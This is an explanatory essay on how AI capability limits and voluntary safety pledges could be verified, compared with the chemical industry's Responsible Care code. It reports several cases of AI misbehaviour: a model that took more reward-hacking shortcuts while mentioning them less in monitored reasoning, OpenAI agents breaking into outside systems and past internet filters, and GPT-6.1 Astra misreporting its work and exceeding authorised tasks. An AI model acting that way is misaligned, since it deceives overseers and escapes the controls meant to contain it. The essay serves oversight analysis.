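Suppose the limit were 0.70 nats per token. A model that needs 175 nats for the 1,000-byte text reaches the limit if its tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens. If the tokenizer produces 200 tokens instead, the same total gives 0.875 nats per token, and the company can keep improving the model until the text takes only 140 nats. Measuring per byte would remove this advantage. A company could still train less on material that resembles the test, or stop pretraining just short of the limit and move the remaining text into a later training stage. OpenAI acknowledges that the boundary between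 stages can blur.

Even an honest company would have reason to shift effort to RL, which the limit would not restrict. Kaplan considers this dangerous, because flawed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals its developers did not intend. He cites Anthropic's automated ratings of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The ratings fall as the pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If larger pretrained models behave better, a limit on pretraining could slow the safer kind of progress.

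This evidence is weak because it covers only four models from one company and because, as Kaplan acknowledges, models are also getting better at recognising tests. RL is also an inefficient substitute for pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of RL than per hour of pretraining. That would slow a company that relied on RL alone, but the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 shows that it could still make substantial progress.

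A limit would also leave companies free to look for better training methods while they waited, a part of Anthropic's argument that *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights. A company that found such a method would still have to obey the limit, but it could make a large jump as soon as it was allowed to continue. Pachocki wants a series of limits, however, and the jump would be small if the second limit were close to the first.

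Kaplan would instead combine several measures: capability benchmarks on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors based inside the companies. He also suggests a delay before a company uses a new model internally to build the next one. The two positions overlap, since Pachocki proposed perplexity "and other measurements" from the start. But OpenAI hasn't named the other measurements, and Kaplan's examples show that much of the monitoring would depend on them.

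A company can track loss during pretraining and stop before it has built the model that people are worried about, which it can't do with benchmarks on finished models. Loss also stays useful for longer. Pachocki observes that GPT-4 had largely exhausted the benchmarks that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. A sensible rule might use whichever warning came first, the loss or the capability score, so that it would cover both GPT-4.5 and o3.

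### What an outsider would need

So far, OpenAI has chosen the measure, the test text and the models to include, and has taken the measurements itself. Microsoft's test showed that another company could use the same data, but it did not check OpenAI's scores. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI's held-out sample is small, and outsiders cannot settle the question from the published chart.

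Someone with access could check a reported perplexity score fairly easily. With the base model, or at least the probabilities it gives to each token, and a text to test it on, they could calculate the score and get the same answer as the company. Unlike Anthropic's automation index, perplexity requires no judgement about who led a piece of work.

It would be better for an outside evaluator to supply the test text. The evaluator could collect new writing and code after a model's training data had been fixed, keep it secret, and run every company's model on it. Companies would then no longer be scored on their own private test sets, and a model would be very unlikely to have seen the text in training. Reporting separate scores for several kinds of text would at least show where a company's choice of training data was affecting its results.

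The evaluator would find it harder to confirm that the company had handed over the right model. Because a worse score would help it stay within a limit, a company might submit an earlier version and keep the stronger one for internal use. The evaluator would need training records and some information about which models the company was running. Those records are much more sensitive than a perplexity score, and a company willing to publish its score might well refuse to share them.

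### Capability is not safety

A verified score would not show that a model was safe, because two models could predict text equally well while one follows instructions honestly and the other deceives its users. Pachocki's scheme uses perplexity to determine when a company owes others some evidence of safety. That evidence must come from other sources, and neither Pachocki's post nor the November statement gives a figure for how monitorable a model must be.

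Measuring that will be difficult. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when told to. He still expects monitors to help detect specific misconduct, such as tampering with evaluations, if companies strengthen the monitors as models grow. Tests also tend to be developed late. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, nobody knew it was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, because the benchmark for that ability did not exist yet.

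OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes its safety tests as proxies, because no company can test a model in every situation it might meet. In one mildly encouraging result, models that did better in a test of whether they respect warnings also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it misjudged how often they would misbehave.

A safety figure can improve while a model's behaviour gets worse, as happened at Google. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report Google published on its new model in October 2026, includes an analysis of a small training run that was not part of any released model. In that run, the model was penalised for taking shortcuts, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The penalty accidentally affected the model's written reasoning.

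Over the run, signs of such shortcuts in the model's actual solutions rose by 26%, according to the passage Cheng quotes, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The frequency of words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%, so someone who watched only that figure would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen about fourfold, from 112 to about 459. Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made it mention them less often in the first run. The direction of the effect is fairly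 clear, but a small run can't show how large it would be in a leading model.

Google deserves credit for publishing this. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz complains that elsewhere in the same report Google compares the new model with different predecessors on different measures, so that the new model always comes out ahead. He also quotes Google's policy of not training models directly against its monitors, which is meant to keep the models' written reasoning informative.

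The danger of OpenAI's proposal is that a monitoring milestone would put companies under pressure to improve the same kind of figure. If they had to show that their models rarely discuss misconduct in their reasoning, the easiest way to pass would be to train the models not to mention it. Google checked the solutions as well as the reasoning, so it could tell whether a model had stopped misbehaving or had only stopped mentioning it. A shared standard would need to require both checks.

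## Safety pledges by AI companies from 2023 to 2026 and how far they were kept

The capability limits that OpenAI proposes would be promises between competitors. AI companies have already made voluntary safety pledges to the Biden White House in July 2023, at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, and alongside President Trump on 29 September 2026. Several companies have also set thresholds for themselves, and in September 2026 OpenAI twice held back its own work on safety grounds.

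### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

- to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour, which is known as red-teaming
- to share information about risks with governments and each other
- to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, since anyone who steals these has the model
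- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to label AI-generated sound and images
- to report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- to research risks to society
- to apply AI to major social problems

The White House created no mechanism to check whether the companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as in the original text, and scored all 16 companies on what each had itself published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers made each of the 480 judgements independently. They disagreed on about a quarter of them, often because the commitments were vague, and the whole team then decided the final score.

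Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The best three in this area, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, met only two of the three indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would have done without a pledge in order to sell the models.

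Some of the high scores are weak evidence that companies kept their pledges. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that generate either and passed by default. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

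### What a zero can mean

A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish information about their work. A company might protect its model weights well but not say how, because a description would help a thief. The reporting commitment also suited some signatories badly, since a few of them largely don't develop models.

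Wang and colleagues count a lack of public evidence against a company. The companies made their promises in public and had spoken in favour of transparency, so the researchers think it fair to expect such evidence. Their rule also treats companies alike, because each can raise its score by publishing more. Every indicator on model weights was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose something without weakening their security.

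These are good reasons to mark a company down for accountability, but they don't show that its weights are poorly protected. The 17% is best read as the share of these practices that companies had publicly demonstrated.

The scores also cannot show whether the pledges changed what companies did. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. A company that would have tested its models anyway keeps its promise without changing its practices. The researchers suggest that each company publish a report six months after making a pledge, setting out what it did about each commitment. Such reports would take little effort and would have clarified many of the zero scores.

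### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. This promise was much easier to check, because an outsider only had to look for the document. Twelve companies published one. Six others had promised to but had not done so when Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed the results in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025): 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

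Researchers at SaferAI scored twelve AI safety frameworks from 0 to 100%, looking mainly at what they commit companies to do. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it organises its decisions. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

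The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, which SaferAI based on its own earlier work and describes as aspirational. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

A fairer standard is what competitors have already promised, since a company can't easily call a commitment impractical when a competitor has made it. For example, if one company scores 60% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 20% and 50%, both average 35%, but a company that matched the better commitment on each would average 55%. Stelling and colleagues put this "peer ceiling" at 54% across all 65 criteria, three times the median. The true ceiling is probably a little lower, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion tends to select scores that the researchers marked too generously.

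The most serious gap is in defining how much risk a company is willing to accept, on which every company scored below 25%. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without any measurable condition, so an outsider can't show that a company has crossed them.

A good framework also doesn't guarantee that a company will act responsibly. Elon Musk's xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. In cybersecurity tests, Grok 4 exceeded thresholds that xAI had included in a draft of the framework but that were no longer in the final version, published in August 2025.

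### Rewriting the promises

A company that sets its own threshold can also change it, and readers may not notice. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, what a commitment covered, when it applied or how firmly it bound the company. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about it. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Companies made 392 material changes in the other eight.

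| What the company's account revealed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That the commitment, or its type, had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| The commitment or its type, but not how it had changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure of 64% "silent" material changes combines the last two rows. The 30% figure is more reliable. Zhu used Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they agreed with Zhu 94% of the time on whether the account pointed to a change at all, but only 76% of the time when they also had to distinguish between the top two rows.

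Of the changes to existing commitments in the frameworks, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to just under half of all material changes.

Companies were also less open about weakening their commitments. On the stricter test, they did not mention 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for instance, had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The next version dropped the doubling and referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide such changes, since the people who write these accounts may be most interested in the new parts.

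Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction, which goes further than the explanations California and the European Union already require. A redline, a copy of the document with all the edits marked, would provide most of this information. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The version it replaced had received the highest score in SaferAI's assessment. Zhu counts 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 were new.

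Anthropic explained at length why it had made the most important change, which loosened commitments that bound it regardless of what other developers did. The usual argument for loosening such commitments is that a company that stops alone may let less careful competitors take the lead and leave the world no safer. Altman and Brockman make a similar point when they ask for shared limits. However, Anthropic's account omitted 27 of the 86 changes, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

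The argument about competitors is serious, but it is strongest when the race is close, which is also when a promise to pause would be most useful. If a company gives up its promise for that reason, outsiders should expect other burdensome promises to be similarly fragile. Still, withdrawing a commitment openly is better than leaving it in the document and ignoring it when it applies.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had already slowed its own training. Axios calls this something of a role reversal.

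### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The other three were chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

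The accord has four layers, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out in detail:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they don't hack or otherwise enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team confirms that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
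3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is a sensible structure, but as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out, the text contains no penalties or enforcement mechanism and doesn't say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. A company that picks its own auditor and writes the standard could get almost anything approved.

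Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". However, none of the four layers gives one company access to another's records, so companies can police only what they can see of their competitors' conduct. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and that the text raises the possibility of turning the four steps into law.

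The accord had no deadlines for its first two months. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, when they met the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump had announced in October. The deadlines below are from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company promised | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form an internal team that monitors model safety | Its size and powers |
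| 31 December 2026 | To hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | To announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | How demanding the plan must be |
| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether companies will use the same ones |
| 31 January 2027 | To aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

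The order of the dates is odd, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor would check. The White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) also has weaker wording towards the end, where the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet.

The dates make this pledge easier to check than the 2023 pledges. By January anyone should be able to ask the six companies who their auditors are. The auditors' findings will be harder to learn, because their reports go to the board committee and none of the four layers requires them to be published. The task force should deliver its own report on the risks and opportunities of AI at about the same time, since Trump gave it 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

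### When OpenAI stopped

Voluntary safety standards sometimes constrain what companies do. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August the company determined that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. In response, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

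On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before resuming, the company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more red-teaming, according to conditions quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

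OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the problems before it resumed training.

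During the same pause, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was more persistent than its predecessor but also more deceptive. In some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

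Both decisions were commercially costly for OpenAI, which was competing with Anthropic and preparing to sell shares to the public. The day before its developer conference, it confirmed that it was withholding the model. The new safeguards were also expensive, and in August the company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored activity. OpenAI's willingness to accept these costs is better evidence of commitment than a high score for a well-written framework.

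OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a company concerned only with profit might have held back the same model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. The September pause is harder to explain commercially, since it stopped work that no customer would have seen, but it followed months of embarrassing incidents.

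OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra under a different threshold from the one it had published. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that OpenAI rated the earlier GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and still released it. That rating led to tighter security and monitoring. GPT-6.1 was stopped by a "bar" for honesty and staying within instructions, and Jain gave no figure for it in public remarks. Altman was similarly imprecise in August, when he wrote that OpenAI had always planned to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety". A threshold with no published figure can work well inside a company that takes it seriously, but outsiders cannot tell when the company has lowered it.

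To its credit, OpenAI disclosed both a precise rule for responding to alerts and the timing of an incident, so outsiders can compare them. In August the company told staff to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. On 20 September its monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Mint. If that was a top-priority alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

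The public has to rely on OpenAI's own statements for much of the rest. People can see that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale, but they can't see the test results or whether staff use the model internally. OpenAI itself judged whether it had met its conditions for resuming training. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

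Outsiders are also more likely to hear about models a company holds back than about models that narrowly passed a test or were released despite failing one. To judge how often OpenAI's standards change its decisions, outsiders would need the results for every major model, released or not, and the thresholds OpenAI set before testing began.

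## Voluntary codes in the chemical industry and the pollution data that tested them

The US chemical industry has the kind of complete record that outsiders lack for AI. In 1989 its main trade association made all its members adopt a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. Federal law already required chemical plants to report how much toxic material they released, whether or not their owners belonged to the association. Researchers could therefore compare toxic releases by members and nonmembers.

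### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

The inventory relies on required self-reporting. The U.S. Code's *Toxic chemical release forms* applies to manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees that use more than 10,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or make or process more than 25,000 pounds. For each such chemical, the plant reports how much entered the air, water and land, and a senior official certifies that the report is accurate and complete.

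Companies have little say in what they report. Congress supplied the original list of chemicals, and the EPA can add a chemical if there is enough evidence that, for example, it causes cancer. Anyone may petition to change the list. If a state governor petitions to add a chemical, it joins the list after 180 days unless the EPA has started to make a rule or explained its refusal. The exception for trade secrets is narrow. It lets a plant withhold the identity of a chemical, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009).

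Plants have far more freedom in how they produce the figures. The law requires no measurements beyond those that other laws already require, and it accepts "reasonable estimates" where data are not readily available. Sphera's *Determination Methods*, a help page for reporting software, lists the codes a plant can use to describe how it reached a number. They cover continuous monitoring, occasional monitoring, emission factors, mass balance and other approaches such as engineering calculations.

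An emission factor is a typical release per unit of production, which the plant multiplies by its output. The result won't show that a valve has started to leak. A mass balance starts with the quantity of a chemical that came into the plant and subtracts the quantity the plant can account for. Suppose a plant buys 1,000,000 pounds of a solvent, ships 940,000 pounds in its products and sends away 50,000 pounds as waste. It would report the remaining 10,000 pounds as released. But if the plant overestimated the amount in its products by just 1%, the true release was about 19,300 pounds, almost twice the reported figure.

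Despite these weaknesses, the inventory gave the public much information it had not had before. A total of 22,569 plants filed 81,891 forms for 1989 and reported releasing or transferring 5.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals. Federal, state and local officials used the data to look for patterns in industrial pollution and to press companies to reduce it.

The reporting requirement sets no limit on releases, so a plant with very high releases can comply fully. Any consequences have to come from neighbours, investors, customers or regulators acting under other laws. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, reports that the chemical industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. Publication may well have contributed, but the Clean Air Act also forced plants to install better equipment during the 1990s, and the total alone doesn't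 show how much of the fall was due to either.

### Checking the reports against the air

Nearly every plant that should report does so. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Data Used for Annual Toxics Release Inventory National Analysis* (2020) found the data 99% complete, partly because the agency followed up with late reporters. The reported numbers can still be wrong.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. Plants reported large falls, but the monitors did not always show similar ones. This is a reason for suspicion but not proof of false reporting, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from sources too small to report.

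Their other test used Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of many large collections of numbers. If the numbers range over several orders of magnitude, the share that begins with the digit d is often close to:

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

In many data sets, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1, 18% with 2 and under 5% with 9. People who invent or guess figures tend not to reproduce this pattern. In the monitors' readings, each higher first digit was rarer than the one before, so de Marchi and Hamilton expected the same of the plants' reports. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not fit the pattern, and de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not estimating these emissions accurately.

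Later evidence is more favourable. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, also applied Benford's law to lead emissions data and used a change in regulation. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) examined total releases from 7,684 sites and found that the first digits closely fitted the expected pattern. It treats this as validation of the data, which overstates the result. If every plant reported half of its true emissions, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the numbers by a constant doesn't change the pattern. Adding up releases of different chemicals could also hide a problem with the data for one of them. Air monitors are the stronger check because they don't depend on what plants report.

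Reporting errors matter less for comparing companies than for measuring total pollution. If members and non-members of a voluntary code both report half of what they release, a researcher can still tell which group is improving faster. The comparison fails only if the two groups make different errors, or if one group's errors change over time.

### What Responsible Care asked of its members

After Bhopal, the public blamed the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. A vice president of Dow Chemical later recalled realising that a company could have the best record in the world and still suffer from a competitor's accident.

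The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care. The programme has ten guiding principles and, in the 1990s, had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to preparing for emergencies. Companies had to adopt it to remain in the association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output.

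The codes listed what companies had to manage but set no performance targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

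Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* reports that at first only a consultant hired to add up the results knew how individual companies were doing. In 1996 the association set its first deadline for full implementation, the end of 1999. It also began giving a board committee the names of companies that were falling behind. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association said it had never expelled anyone. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

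Companies can free ride on such a code, benefiting from others' efforts without making any themselves. Suppose one company spends $10 million on safety, and the resulting improvement in the industry's reputation is worth $20 million to all chemical companies together. A company with 5% of the industry's business would receive only $1 million of that benefit, so it would do better to leave the spending to others. A company with 60% would receive $12 million, so it would have reason to spend the money even if nobody else did. This may be why large companies led the programme.

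Joining a code without changing anything can be even more attractive to a company than staying out. After an accident, a member can cite the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice, and outsiders may struggle to tell it apart from better companies that use the same logo. Companies with poor records have the most to gain from this. King and Lenox therefore had reason to think that members might improve faster because of peer pressure and shared expertise, or might try less hard because membership protected them.

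### Members improved more slowly

In a 2000 study, King and Lenox used the inventory to follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but these members owned about a third of the plants.

The listed chemicals differ so much in toxicity that adding up pounds of pollution would have been misleading. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by the smallest spill that triggers an emergency report, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A pound of arsenic therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. On this scale, a plant that releases 100,000 pounds less alcohol and 100 pounds more arsenic has become worse, even though its total releases have fallen by 99,900 pounds.

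They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its pollution was above or below that estimate. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size. This kept companies from looking badly managed only because they were large or made inherently dirty products.

Companies were more likely to be members if they had high emissions for their part of the industry, were large, concentrated on chemicals, or had well-known names. After 1990, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

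A second version of the analysis added a separate constant for each company or plant, to allow for lasting differences that the data didn't capture. The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This method can detect an effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is therefore fairly weak evidence that the code slowed improvement, but neither version gave any sign that it helped.

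King and Lenox acknowledge other explanations. If members were more careful to report everything in 1990, they would have looked dirtier than they were. They may also have made progress that the inventory doesn't record, such as transporting chemicals more safely. Although members improved no faster after 1990 than before, the industry as a whole improved faster, so the code may have helped by drawing attention to companies outside it.

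The figures for non-members were essential to this finding. Suppose members had cut their emissions by 40% and non-members by 55%. If only members had published figures, the association could have presented the 40% in good faith as proof that its programme was working, and nobody could have shown otherwise. The data also began in 1987, before the code existed, so the researchers had a baseline that no member could adjust later. King and Lenox observe that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

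### Would the members have been dirtier anyway?

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary code, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Those that find pollution hardest to reduce may join to get help or improve their image, and the code would then look useless even if it helped them. If members were instead already planning to clean up, their progress would make the code look effective even if it did nothing.

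In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. Suppose Dow has a plant in New Jersey that faces strong local pressure to clean up. That pressure makes Dow more likely to join Responsible Care, and if it does, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to that plant. If membership works, pollution at the Louisiana plant should fall compared with a similar plant whose owner had no such reason to join.

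Economists call such an outside influence an instrumental variable. For companies with several plants, the researchers used characteristics of the other plants, including their neighbourhoods and the air-pollution rules that applied to them. They also used whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, whether it had been a member in the previous year, and how common membership was in its part of the industry.

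An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. Its main estimates of the effect of membership on air pollution per employee ranged from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Plants in the sample were reducing their pollution by about 4% a year, so this increase would cancel more than three years of progress.

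The difference between the two versions is a reason not to rely on the exact figure. The method also assumes that what a company learns at one plant doesn't make it cheaper to reduce pollution at another. This is doubtful, but if the Louisiana plant did benefit from what Dow learned in New Jersey, the method would count that benefit as an effect of the code and make the code look more effective than it was. Membership before 1989 is a less convincing instrument because long-standing members might differ in ways that the controls for size and past pollution don't fully capture, such as owning older plants.

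In the early version, the researchers also checked whether the code had helped particular kinds of plant. The dirtiest plants did somewhat better than the rest, perhaps because they had the most to learn or faced the most pressure. But the researchers could attribute a statistically significant reduction to the code at only about 1% of participating plants. Both studies therefore support the same conclusion, and the later one makes it harder to argue that Responsible Care worked but happened to attract difficult cases.

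### What the code did for reputations

Responsible Care seems to have been much better at protecting the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal. For each accident, they calculated how far the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved from their expected values over the next five days. Their sample included 735 companies.

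| Period | Average fall in the share price of other companies in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–1984) | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–1989) | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | Negligible |

For comparison, an average accident lowered the responsible company's share price by about 1.4%. In the late 1980s, then, other chemical companies' shares fell almost as much as those of the company that had the accident.

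A before-and-after comparison could reflect fading memories of Bhopal, but Barnett and King added the time since the disaster to their model and found that it had no significant effect. They also found that the improvement came from accidents at member companies, which now did less damage to other companies. Non-members received as much protection as members. This is close to a textbook case of free riding, yet enough companies stayed in the programme to keep it going.

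Barnett and King think communication probably explains the effect. Members gave thousands of plant tours, met local officials and coordinated their response when something went wrong. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said its openness had eased his fears, although he still didn't expect industry to be safe all the time. People who already understand the risks at a plant may learn less from an accident there, and so have less reason to think worse of other plants.

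It is hard to say whether the public should welcome this. If people had overestimated the danger after Bhopal, better information would have corrected a mistake. But the code reassured investors even though its members reduced pollution no faster than other companies. Fear of losing money after bad news is part of a company's incentive to improve, so a programme that reduces those losses can weaken that incentive. Barnett and King measured how markets reacted to accidents, not how often accidents happened, so their results can't show whether investors were right to be reassured.

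The code did change some practices. Nash describes interviews at 16 mid-sized chemical companies, where researchers found that all had begun to audit the safety of the carriers they used. Several trained their distributors, and a few stopped using distributors that fell short. None of these changes would reduce the releases that the inventory records from a member's own plants.

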